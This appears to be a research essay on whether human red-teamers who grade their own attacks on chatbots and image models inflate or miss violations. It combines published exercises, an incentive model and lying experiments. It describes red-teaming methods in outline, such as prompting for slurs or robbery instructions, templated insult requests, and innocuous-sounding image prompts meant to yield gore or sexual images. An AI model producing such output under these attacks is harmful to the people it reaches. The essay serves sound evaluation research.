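# Conflicts of interest when human red-teamers grade the failures they elicit

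## What does it mean for red-teamers to grade their own attacks, and who works this way?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone with worse intentions does. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, where a red team played the enemy, to computer security. A red-teamer, or attacker, tests a chatbot mostly by writing messages meant to draw out an answer it should not give, such as a slur or instructions for a robbery. With an AI agent, which can act on a computer, the red-teamer may instead try to make it take a forbidden action.

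Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that 190 relied on software and 38 on people. People who attack by hand have just read the system's answer, so having them judge it is the cheapest option, and some exercises do this.

A violation is an output or action that breaks the rule an exercise is testing. A red-teamer who says that an attempt produced a violation is making a claim, and a red-teamer who also gives the attack a verdict or score is giving a self-grade. An independent grader is a person who judges the transcript, did not make the attack and gains nothing from the verdict. An automated judge is a program or AI model that does the same job. Some exercises also have an adjudicator, a person or panel that settles disputed verdicts.

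Most exercises summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced a violation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge, which can be a person or a program, as a function J that takes the original request and the system's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of J over all attempts. The paper separates J from a second function, s, which returns the correct answer under the exercise's own definition, such as whether a response breaks a company's written policy. The people running an exercise want the average of s, but they normally have no direct access to s, so they use J instead.

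A false claim reports a violation where the exercise's own rule finds none, whether the attacker made the claim in error or on purpose. A missed violation is a real one that nobody claimed or recognised. False claims that the judge accepts raise the success rate, and missed violations lower it.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how much graders can disagree. Someone asks a chatbot to write fake news, and it produces an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, noting that the story is false. A program that searches only for phrases of refusal will count this as a successful attack because the chatbot did not refuse. A human reader may count it as a failed attack because the joke could not plausibly harm anyone. Suppose the attacker grades the result on a scale from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).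 The attacker could easily defend a 3, having asked for fake news and received some. A stranger reading the same transcript might give it a 0, even if both are grading honestly.

A written rule would narrow that gap, but many studies lack their own. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported attack success rates, five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

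### Anthropic's exercise of 2022

Between November 2021 and June 2022, the AI company Anthropic ran a large exercise in which red-teamers graded their own attacks. The models were small by later standards, but Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the exercise in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. About 50 of these workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the grading habits of a few dozen people strongly affect the data.

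The instructions told workers to make an AI assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They suggested some topics, asked for creativity, and discouraged attempts to get plain swearing. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. The conversation typically lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two replies from the assistant and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad. Each task consisted of five conversations.

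The workers graded at two points, first by choosing the more harmful of two replies and then by giving a final rating. The choice always marks one reply as more harmful, even when both are harmless. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. The final rating is fully a self-grade, and the company reported its average as one of two main measures of attack success. Workers reported success in about 35% of attempts. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4.

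Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and they relied on the workers to decide for themselves. Under that rule, a worker's claim to have elicited a harmful response was false only if the worker didn't believe it. Separate reviewers later regraded a sample of the transcripts and could disagree with the attackers, but there was no written standard to show who was right.

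Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The company estimated that they could finish at least two sets an hour, which would earn them at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork participants earned $20 an hour. The paper describes no extra pay for each failure found, so a worker who rated all five conversations 0 apparently earned as much as one who rated them all 4. Workers did not know which of several models they were attacking, so they could not have graded one more kindly because of its name.

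The attackers in this exercise therefore graded themselves but were not paid directly for success. The 35% figure may be too high or too low, but we cannot use it to determine how a success bonus would affect self-grades.

### From self-grading to no grading at all

Red-teamers still grade their own attacks in some recent work. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that faces a stereotype of inferiority. In 45-minute sessions, they tried to make chatbots express that stereotype. They rated each attempt on a four-point scale that ran up to "Definitely Broke the Rule", with an extra option for cases too ambiguous to judge. Of 82 attempts, 52 were rated successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The attack success rate is 63%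 if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes, a range that forced yes-or-no ratings would not have shown.

A serious reason to let these attackers grade is that people who have lived with a stereotype may recognise mild forms of it that an outsider would miss. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than non-members did.

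Self-grading can also happen during the attack. Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions from a 2021 exercise at Meta, in which people were told to provoke a chatbot into using offensive language and to mark whether each of its replies would be acceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online.

In other exercises, the attacker claims a success and someone else verifies it. In a prize contest connected with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, entrants submitted their attacks and the organisers reviewed the results. The attacker still decides what reaches the reviewer, so independent reviewers may never see a real violation that the attacker fails to notice or does not think worth submitting.

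Human checking becomes impractical as an exercise grows. One contest organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a single competition had produced more than 2 million chats, far too many to hire people to read. The usual solution is to have a program judge the attacks. Attackers then no longer grade their own work, but they still choose what to submit, and the program may make errors of its own.

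Some exercises separate attacking from grading completely. They keep all the transcripts, and independent graders or automated judges assess them without asking for the attacker's opinion. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers, of which 39 used classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe), 35 used AI models as judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotation. Many papers used more than one method. These figures show that the research relies heavily on automated judges, but they do not separate human attackers from automated ones, so they are weak evidence of how often human attackers leave the grading to others.

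### How common is self-grading?

Neither of the two most relevant studies counts how often red-teamers grade their own attacks. Feffer and colleagues report that human red-teamers most commonly prompted the system, and that some were also instructed to review the output. Their appendix lists 17 of the 38 manual exercises under prompting and four under evaluation, and gives no role for the other 17. These counts can make grading by attackers look rarer than it was, because the exercises under prompting include the Anthropic, Meta and Korean ones, and a more detailed table in the same paper records that attackers in all three also reviewed output.

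Three out of 38 is therefore a minimum. The detailed table covers only five exercises, and Feffer and colleagues picked those for their variety, so three out of five would be a poor estimate too. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who had built or reused red-teaming datasets. Eight included some human evaluation or inspection, and most relied on automated judges because of the volume of output. The sample was mostly academic, with 15 PhD students and only three people from industry. The interviewers asked how practitioners judged outputs but did not count how many attackers graded their own attempts. A fair guess is that self-grading by hired attackers is a minority practice in academic research, where automated judges are the default. The interviews offer very little evidence about the contractors and in-house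 teams that test commercial models.

The double role can also take a less obvious form. For these practitioners, evaluation meant finding out whether their own red-teaming technique had broken the model. One inspected outputs by hand and then wrote the instructions for the AI judge. Another used three automated judges, including one he had built. Several recruited students or collaborators at their own institutions as human graders. None of this is improper, and a small research team may have no alternative. Still, a researcher who invents an attack and also chooses or builds its judge has some influence over the verdict, even without rating any outputs.

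### What a self-grader may have at stake

Money is the most visible stake, but it matters here only if the payment depends on the verdict. Feffer and colleagues list 12 of the 38 manual exercises as offering monetary incentives and two as offering other kinds. The sums range from $38 for a session in the Korean study to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals. Some exercises reward performance. With a success bonus or a prize, a higher rating could earn the attacker more, provided the organisers accepted the attacker's own rating. In the Korean study it could not, because participants were entitled to the full $38 even if they stopped early.

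Reputation can give an attacker a stake in the result even without payment. A researcher with a new attack method has a better paper if the method succeeds often, and a professional tester wants the client to see findings. The stake can also be personal. The Korean participants came to see themselves as protecting their own community from harm, and someone with that purpose may well prefer to believe that an attack exposed a problem. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this affected the ratings.

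Wanting to finish quickly gives a worker a reason to spend less time on a grade, but not to prefer a particular grade. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers earned more per hour if they worked faster, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some used templates. These workers would ask for an insulting term for some group that started with a given letter, then change the group and the letter. The same pressure could lead a worker to give the final rating little thought. Careless grades would certainly be noisier, but there is no obvious reason for them to be too high or too low on average.

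Graders who have not attacked anything themselves may also rush. One practitioner who hired Mechanical Turk workers only to check a classifier's verdicts told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that anonymous annotators may work carelessly to earn money quickly. Anthropic removed the reward for speed by paying its separate reviewers at least $20 an hour, though it did so mainly for their welfare, on advice that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. In the Korean study, 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was not long enough, which suggests that they were not trying to finish quickly.

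## Why would a stake in the verdict change the verdict?

Suppose a company pays red-teamers a bonus, b, for each violation they claim, and an independent grader checks any given claim with probability a. If the grader rejects a claim, the red-teamer gets no bonus and incurs a penalty, F, such as a fine or the loss of future work.

An attacker who knows that an attempt failed can still claim a success. The attacker collects b if nobody checks, which happens with probability 1 − a, and loses F if the grader checks and rejects the claim. The average gain from a knowingly false claim is therefore:

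(1 − a)b − aF

A false claim earns money on average whenever a, the share of claims the grader checks, is below b/(b + F), where b is the bonus and F is the penalty. With a bonus of $2 and a penalty of $8, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If the grader checks 10% of claims, a false one earns $1 on average, which is $1.80 in expected bonus minus $0.80 in expected penalty. If the grader checks 30%, a false claim loses $1 on average.

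In the simplest scheme, the company pays only for claims that survive and does not penalize the rest, so F is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. An attacker whose claim is rejected earns the same as if they had not made it, so someone who cares only about money should claim every attempt unless the grader checks every claim.

A company can also make F large without fining anyone. If one rejected claim costs the attacker future work worth $50, the threshold for a $2 bonus falls to 2/52, or about 4%. This threat is weaker for an attacker who was about to stop working for the company.

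In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, b was apparently zero, so under the model those workers had no financial reason to inflate or deflate their ratings.

### When the attacker is unsure

So far the attacker has known that the claim is false. Red-teamers often don't know, because the rule is vague or the output is borderline. Let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance that a grader would uphold the claim. The attacker now loses out only if the grader both checks the claim and rejects it, which has probability a(1 − p). Claiming is worthwhile, or at least costs nothing on average, if:

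a(1 − p) ≤ b/(b + F)

If the bonus stays at $2 and the penalty at $8, and the grader checks half of all claims, the attacker should stay silent unless p is at least 60%. At p = 50%, making the claim would lose the attacker 50 cents on average.

That silence is a problem if half of such attempts really are violations, because the penalty stops attackers from reporting violations the company wanted to hear about. The table shows how confident an attacker must be to report an attempt under different penalties, with a $2 bonus in each case.

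| Share of claims checked | No penalty | $8 penalty | $18 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | none | none | 50% |
| 25% | none | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | none | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | none | 80% | 90% |

With an $8 penalty, a check rate of 21% is enough to deter an attacker who is certain that the grader would reject the claim. An attacker who sees at least a 5% chance of success should still make the claim at that rate. Raising the rate to 50% would therefore discourage many doubtful claims without deterring any more hopeless ones.

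In practice a company might still want the higher rate, because graders make mistakes that a dishonest attacker can exploit. An attacker who knows that an output broke no rule, but thinks a hurried grader would accept it as a failure 50% of the time, has the same expected payoff as one who honestly gives a borderline case even odds. No choice of a and F can therefore deter the first attacker without also deterring the second. A better grader or a clearer rule can, because either one lowers p for the false claim.

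Attackers would stay silent much less often under a different payment rule. Suppose the company drops the success bonus and has graders check a random sample of all attempts. It then pays the attacker for each verdict that matches the grader's. Whatever the size of the payment, the attacker does best by claiming a failure whenever p, the chance that the grader would agree, is above 50%. This works only if graders also read the unclaimed attempts, and it rewards attackers for predicting the graders' verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

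### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

In many experiments with dice and coins, economists have found that people who face no checks claim the bonus far less often than the model predicts. Under the model, they would always claim it.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, gave students in Zurich a six-sided die at the end of unrelated experiments. Each student rolled it privately and typed in the result. A roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, worth about 80 US cents each, and a six paid nothing. The instructions encouraged students to roll several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but said that only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room, so a student could report any number, including a better one from a later roll, with no risk of exposure.

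If everyone had been honest, each payoff would have made up about 16.7% of reports. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported the top payoff of five francs, 27% reported four and only 6.4% reported zero. Nobody has a financial reason to report zero falsely, so the students who reported zero had presumably rolled a six. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the honest share was about six times 6.4%, or 39%. A similar calculation from the excess of fives puts the share who lied as much as possible at no more than 22%.

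Many of the others seem to have lied partially. Students claimed four francs much more often than chance would predict, so some must have improved their result without taking the maximum. In a small extra experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose a payoff between zero and five francs, with no die and so nothing to lie about, and 15% still took less than five. Some of the restraint in the main experiment may therefore have come from not wanting to look greedy.

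The pattern holds far beyond Zurich. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average that honest reporting would produce and 1 means everyone reports the most profitable result, the average was 0.234. In a typical task with a maximum payment of $1, honest people would take home 50 cents on average, and participants took home 62, giving up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

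In experiments, raising the payoff for lying has had little effect on how much people lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs for 80 students and found no clear effect. Abeler and colleagues compared studies in which the possible gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and reports barely changed with the amount. These results are hard to explain even if the model gives each person a fixed dislike of lying, worth a certain sum of money. Someone who would pay $3 to avoid telling a lie would turn down a dishonest $2 but accept a dishonest $5, so higher stakes should produce many more lies.

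So halving a small success bonus would probably do little to reduce deliberate false claims, and doubling it might do little to increase them. I would not extend this to contest prizes of thousands of dollars, which are far larger than the payments in these studies.

### Being honest and looking honest

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could later see each true result. They used a double-blind procedure to reassure participants that a lie would have no material consequences, such as exclusion from later studies. Participants still exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was private. In the model's terms, the researchers' ability to check reduced false reports even when F was close to zero.

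In another experiment, participants drew from an urn with two possible results, and the researchers varied the chance of drawing the one that paid more. When that chance rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. One explanation is that reporting the higher-paying result attracts less suspicion when that result is more common. The finding also fits other motives, such as dislike of being worse off than other people, but those explanations fit the full set of experiments less well. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest.

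If red-teamers behave the same way, false claims should be more common against a weak model than a strong one, because a claim to have broken a model that everyone else breaks will draw less scrutiny than a claim to have broken one that almost never fails. None of these studies tested this on red-teamers, but an organiser could do so fairly easily by having independent graders review equal numbers of claims against both kinds of model.

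Appearances mattered even more in the experiment described in *Honest Lies*, where 95% of participants accepted a cost to keep looking honest, while only 44% showed a preference for honesty for its own sake. Once participants had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could. That would be a problem for any exercise that checks its most trusted attackers less often, because a long record of upheld claims may be good evidence of skill but could also provide cover for later false ones.

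Evidence is mixed on whether people lie more with experience. Among the 111 Zurich students who took part at least twice, in separate sessions, the share reporting four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second, and the estimated share who lied fully rose to 42%. In the much larger collection by Abeler and colleagues, however, repetition went with somewhat lower reports. Many of those repeated reports came one after another within a single experiment, whereas the Zurich students came back later and had time to think about how the task worked.

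Professional red-teamers have both kinds of experience, since they may file hundreds of claims over months. A few people often do most of the red-teaming, as they did for Anthropic. If even five of its busiest workers had learned to exaggerate, the dataset would contain many exaggerated grades.

Repeated reports help identify the worst offenders, because luck can explain one winning coin toss but almost certainly not 30 in a row. In the repeated-toss experiments that Abeler and colleagues examined, fewer than one participant in 20 always reported the winning side. Most were honest or reported slightly more wins than they had. An organiser who looks only for attackers with implausibly perfect records will therefore miss most of the exaggeration.

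Much of this research used students, whom companies don't usually hire to attack chatbots. Suri, Goldstein and Mason ran the die-roll task on Mechanical Turk and again found that people exaggerated, but by much less than they could have. The meta-study includes their data, from 674 people in two countries. In *Deterring cheating in online environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) studied 2,378 Mechanical Turk workers and 632 students. They found significant cheating, and asking people to agree to an honour code did little to stop it. A line in the instructions asking red-teamers to grade honestly is easy to add, but these results give no reason to rely on it.

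### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditing pollution is closer to professional grading than rolling a die, which takes a few seconds and requires no judgement. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors had a stake in the verdict, although they had not produced the pollution they measured and so were not grading their own work.

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Normally each factory chooses its own auditor, pays it directly and can hire a different one next time. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state regulator to change these terms for them.

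To check the ordinary audits, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings within the legal limits, but the engineers found 56% within them, so roughly 29% of all readings were falsely reported as legal. The gap was even wider for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

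The false readings were also modest. For particulates, 73% of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. The auditors could have pleased the factories by reporting almost no pollution, but most chose numbers that passed without attracting attention, much as some students in Zurich reported four francs instead of five.

The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues ruled out the explanation that better auditors had signed up for the reformed scheme. Some firms audited factories under both sets of terms during the same year, and those firms reported more violations under the new terms.

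It is harder to say which of the new terms mattered, because the researchers introduced several together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the usual terms reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
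- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment cut b, the reward for a convenient verdict. The rechecks raised a, and accuracy pay created an explicit F. The experiment had too few factories to test each change separately, so we cannot tell whether the 20% check rate would have been enough if factories had still chosen their own auditors.

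Higher pay may also have mattered simply because it covered the cost of the work. Auditors under the old terms often charged less than it cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that they did not take all of them. Some of the false reports were probably a way of skipping that work. Duflo and colleagues argue, however, that without checks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before.

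Auditors under the new terms were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before anyone had specified a penalty for inaccuracy. The other changes must therefore have had some effect by themselves, perhaps because auditors feared losing later assignments. Reported pollution then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy pay began. This is decent evidence that accuracy pay mattered, but it is weaker than the main result because it holds only if nothing else changed at the same time.

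The Gujarat factories wanted clean reports, so their auditors erred toward reporting too few violations. A red-teamer with a success bonus has the opposite incentive, to report too many failures. But a red-teaming contractor who wants to be hired again by a client hoping to launch on time has much the same incentive as the auditors. Predicting the direction of a grader's error therefore requires knowing who pays the grader and what result they want, as well as knowing that the grader has a stake.

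### Bias without dishonesty

The model and the dice experiments both concern people who know the truth and decide whether to report it. A stake could also change what people believe. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. On that view, even an honest auditor in that position would produce biased audits.

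The Gujarat results don't show whether this is right. The same firms became much more accurate under the new terms, so their bias was not fixed, and an auditor who invents a reading is hardly making a sincere mistake. But the new terms also loosened the tie between auditor and factory, as Bazerman and colleagues would have recommended.

Medical trials provide a cleaner comparison. Many medical outcomes require judgement, such as whether a wound has healed or a patient's depression has improved. In some trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received, and a second assesses the same patients blinded, meaning without knowing the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled trials of this kind in 2012 and found that unblinded assessors tended to report larger benefits from the experimental treatment.

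Both assessors judged the same patients, so differences between the patients cannot explain the gap. An assessor who hopes that a new drug works can produce such a gap without fraud, by deciding a few borderline cases in the drug's favour while sincerely believing each verdict. A red-teamer who has spent half an hour steering a chatbot towards a forbidden answer may read its reply with similar hope.

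Penalties are a poor remedy for this kind of error. In the earlier example, with a $2 bonus, an $8 penalty and a 50% check rate, an attacker who believes that a claim has an 80% chance of being upheld expects to gain $1 by making it. If the real chance is 40%, the attacker loses $1 on average. The penalty does not prevent the claim, because the attacker expects to profit. Repeated rejections might eventually correct the attacker's judgement, but only if the grader explains them.

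Blinding removes information that could sway the verdict. An independent grader can judge a transcript without knowing who made the attack, which model it targeted or how much the attacker was paid. Attackers who grade their own transcripts still know what they were trying to do, as Anthropic's workers did even though they didn't know which model they faced.

### What carries over to red teaming

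The finding that people exaggerate in moderation probably carries over best to red-team grading, which leaves plenty of room for small exaggerations. A worker grading on a scale from 0 to 4 can raise a 2 to a 3 and feel that they have changed little. If the only grades are success and failure, a worker can count a few doubtful attempts as successes and still mark the hopeless ones as failures. I expect a bonus for successes to produce many slightly inflated records and a few heavily inflated ones.

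The rates of misreporting in the dice experiment should not be applied to red-teaming. In Zurich, only the student saw the roll, whereas red-team organisers usually keep the whole transcript. A claim that a chatbot gave instructions for a robbery is easy to disprove if the transcript contains only a refusal. Since people exaggerate less when someone could discover the truth, red-teamers may well invent successes less often than students invent dice rolls.

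The transcript helps much less when the dispute is about harm. Careful graders can disagree about a case like the pizza-powered Tesla, whereas a die shows one number and a pollution reading is either above or below a legal limit. When an exercise has no written definition of harm, as Anthropic's did not, p stays well above zero for almost any claim, and checking is much less effective against exaggeration.

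This also makes the amount of dishonesty hard to measure. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi knew how often fair dice land on each number, so they could estimate how many students lied. Nobody knows in advance how often an honest attacker would succeed against a particular model. If attackers with a success bonus claim success on 40% of their attempts and attackers on hourly pay claim it on 30%, inflated claims might explain the difference, but the bonus may also have made people try harder or choose easier targets. An organiser can narrow this down by giving both sets of transcripts to independent graders who don't know how anyone was paid, and comparing the share of each group's claims that they reject.

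## How far do attackers' grades differ from independent ones?

Several published exercises include both attackers' grades and independent ones, and the gap between them depends heavily on the kind of harm. In one contest, independent raters found almost as many sexual images as the attackers had reported but confirmed almost none of the reported stereotypes. In a US government pilot, independent graders seem to have found more violations than the attackers did. None of these exercises varied what attackers stood to gain from a favourable grade, so they provide little evidence about why the grades differ.

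### Anthropic's three reviewers

After its 2022 exercise, Anthropic randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers grade each sampled transcript. It had given one model a long prompt with examples of good behaviour and trained the other to be harmless. The reviewers used the attackers' 0-to-4 scale and answered nearly the same question. The random samples included attacks that the attackers had rated as failures, so the reviewers could find violations the attackers had missed as well as successes they had wrongly claimed.

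Ganguli and colleagues reported the results as kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the share of pairs of grades that match, and C is the share that would match by chance. Suppose each grader counts 35% of attacks as successes, the share the attackers reported across the whole exercise. Two people grading at random at that rate would both say "success" about 12% of the time and both say "failure" about 42% of the time. They would agree on roughly 55% of attacks, which gives a kappa of 0.

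On the full five-point scale, kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted grades of 3 and 4 as successes and lower grades as failures. Part of that rise comes from merging the grades, which removes many small disagreements. This version of kappa penalizes a 3 against a 4 as much as a 0 against a 4. Without the attacker, the three reviewers' kappa was 0.55 on the success-or-failure scale.

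If every grader judged 35% of attacks successful, the kappa of 0.49 among all four graders means that about 77% of pairs of grades matched, and the kappa of 0.55 among the three reviewers means that about 80% did. Three of the six possible pairs of graders include the attacker, so the attacker and a reviewer must have agreed about 74% of the time for the overall average to be 77%. They would then disagree on about 26 attacks in 100, compared with about 20 for two reviewers. This estimate is rough, since attackers and reviewers may not have found success equally often, but it suggests that most of the disagreement would have remained if a fourth independent reviewer had replaced the attacker.

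Ganguli and colleagues described the agreement as poor to fair. They found it consistent with the agreement in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, an earlier dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

Kappa is the same whichever of two graders gives the higher grades, so it does not show who was more generous. The paper reports no average for the reviewers' ratings to compare with the attackers' average. The public dataset includes each attacker's rating and the topic labels that reviewers added to the 1,000 sampled transcripts, but not the reviewers' ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these attackers overrated or underrated themselves, although Anthropic could find out by comparing the two averages.

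### Self-grades against a trained harm score

For its second measure of success, Anthropic used the model it had trained on the workers' choices between replies. The model scored every reply, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply.

Attackers' grades and independent ones gave similar results across different kinds of model. On both measures, the hardest system to attack was one that generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two scored least harmful. Workers did not know which system they were facing, so their self-grades clearly carried information about it.

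Among the models that Anthropic had trained to be harmless, the harm score improved steadily as size rose from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but self-grades showed no clear trend. Workers may have overrated their attacks on the larger models, perhaps because even a mild insult feels like a triumph when harmful output is hard to elicit.

The harm score can't independently confirm that, because the scorer was trained on the attackers' own choices. Anthropic had also trained these models to earn good harm scores, and it paired larger models with larger scorers. Larger models may have become less harmful, or they may only have become better at earning good scores. Attacks with higher self-grades had worse harm scores on average, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same self-grade.

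### Adversarial Nibbler

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to attack text-to-image models. Entrants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produced unsafe images, such as a request for sleeping kittens with red paint on their stomachs. For each prompt, the entrant saw up to 12 images, picked one that seemed harmful and said what kind of harm it showed. Between July and October 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, and one person submitted more than a third of them.

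Fourteen professional raters trained in safety annotation then checked the submissions, with five raters for each pair. They answered the same questions as the entrants and also judged whether the prompt itself was safe. Participants on Dynabench, the contest's platform, usually check each other's data, but the organisers thought it unethical to make entrants look at other people's disturbing images. The raters got 92% of the image verdicts right on hidden test items with known answers, and they spent about five minutes on each pair, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of what follows.

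An entrant earned 0.2 points for each rater who called the prompt safe and the image unsafe, up to one point per submission. The organisers multiplied each entrant's total by a creativity score, which rewarded variety in prompts and kinds of failure. The best entrants ranked high on a public leaderboard, and all entrants had a chance to publish their findings at a workshop.

An entrant's verdict therefore counted only if a rater shared it. In the model from the previous section, the raters checked every claim, but a rejected claim carried no penalty. Entrants had good reason to submit anything that might convince even one rater.

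The people who submitted the images considered all of them unsafe, but a majority of raters called about 29% of them safe. This figure is somewhat low because Quaye and colleagues counted an image as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe, even if some of the other raters were unsure.

The contest's full rule also required a safe prompt. Quaye and colleagues' breakdown of the raters' verdicts implies that only about 31% of submissions had both a safe prompt and an unsafe image by the same majority rule, compared with 71% when only the image counted. The lower figure is weaker evidence about self-grading, because the form did not ask entrants to judge the prompt. Quaye and colleagues suggest that raters often recognised the unsafe intent behind prompts that automated filters had passed.

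The pattern is much more uneven across kinds of harm. The table shows how many images received each label, and an image could have more than one.

| Kind of harm | Submitters | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
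| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

These are category totals, so the raters may have given a label to different images from the ones the submitters had in mind. For sexual images, the raters confirmed at most 769 out of 821.

Even without matching labels image by image, the gap on stereotypes is large. Attackers claimed to have found stereotypes in 407 images, but a majority of raters saw them in only three, so they can have confirmed at most three of the claims. At least 257 of the 407 images did not get the label from any rater. Raters may have thought some of the 407 unsafe for another reason, but a majority called roughly 450 images safe, and nearly all the images with rejected stereotype claims could be among them.

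Raters also reported harms that submitters had not. Submitters gave 36 images the hate label, while 119 got it from at least one of their five raters, so at least 83 got it only from raters. But one vote out of five is a lenient threshold, and only four images got the label from a majority. Wan and colleagues likewise found that, for text attacks, the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

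The contest could not measure missed violations in the same way. Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts but submitted only about 1,240. Automated classifiers labelled the attempts, but the human raters saw only the submissions, so they could lower the number of violations but not raise it.

### The NIST pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, collected grades from both attackers and independent annotators in a pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each application had to discuss television without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions or give accurate travel information. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rule, then recorded how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded. Annotators read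 the conversations, not just those with claimed successes, and recorded whether the application had broken its rule.

NIST (2025) converted the answers to scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published examples for three applications.

| Task | Red-teamers' reports of success | Annotators' findings of violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planning | 1.98 | 3.87 |
| Television without spoilers | 3.13 | 5.40 |
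| Meal planning | 1.89 | 4.24 |

The annotators' score is higher in all three rows, whereas inflated self-grades would make the red-teamers' score higher. Red-teamers may have missed some violations. Under NIST's rules, an application also failed if it withheld information it should have given, and a red-teamer looking for spoilers could easily disregard an unnecessary refusal. The instructions did mention this kind of failure, however.

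The whole gap could come from a difference in what the two scores count. Suppose a red-teamer tries five attacks in one conversation and succeeds once. The red-teamer reports one success in five, while the annotator marks the conversation as containing a violation. The annotator's score will probably be higher even though the two people agree about every reply. NIST did not design these two questions as a matched pair and did not compare them in this way. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), who explain the scores in *Branching Out*, also caution that the pilot results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that attackers underreport, but it does show that independent grading need not lower the count.

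### Did attackers inflate their grades for gain?

These datasets contain little evidence that attackers inflate their grades for gain. Anthropic's workers received no bonus for successful attacks, yet they still disagreed with reviewers on perhaps a quarter of attacks. Reviewers, who had no stake in the grades, disagreed with each other almost as often.

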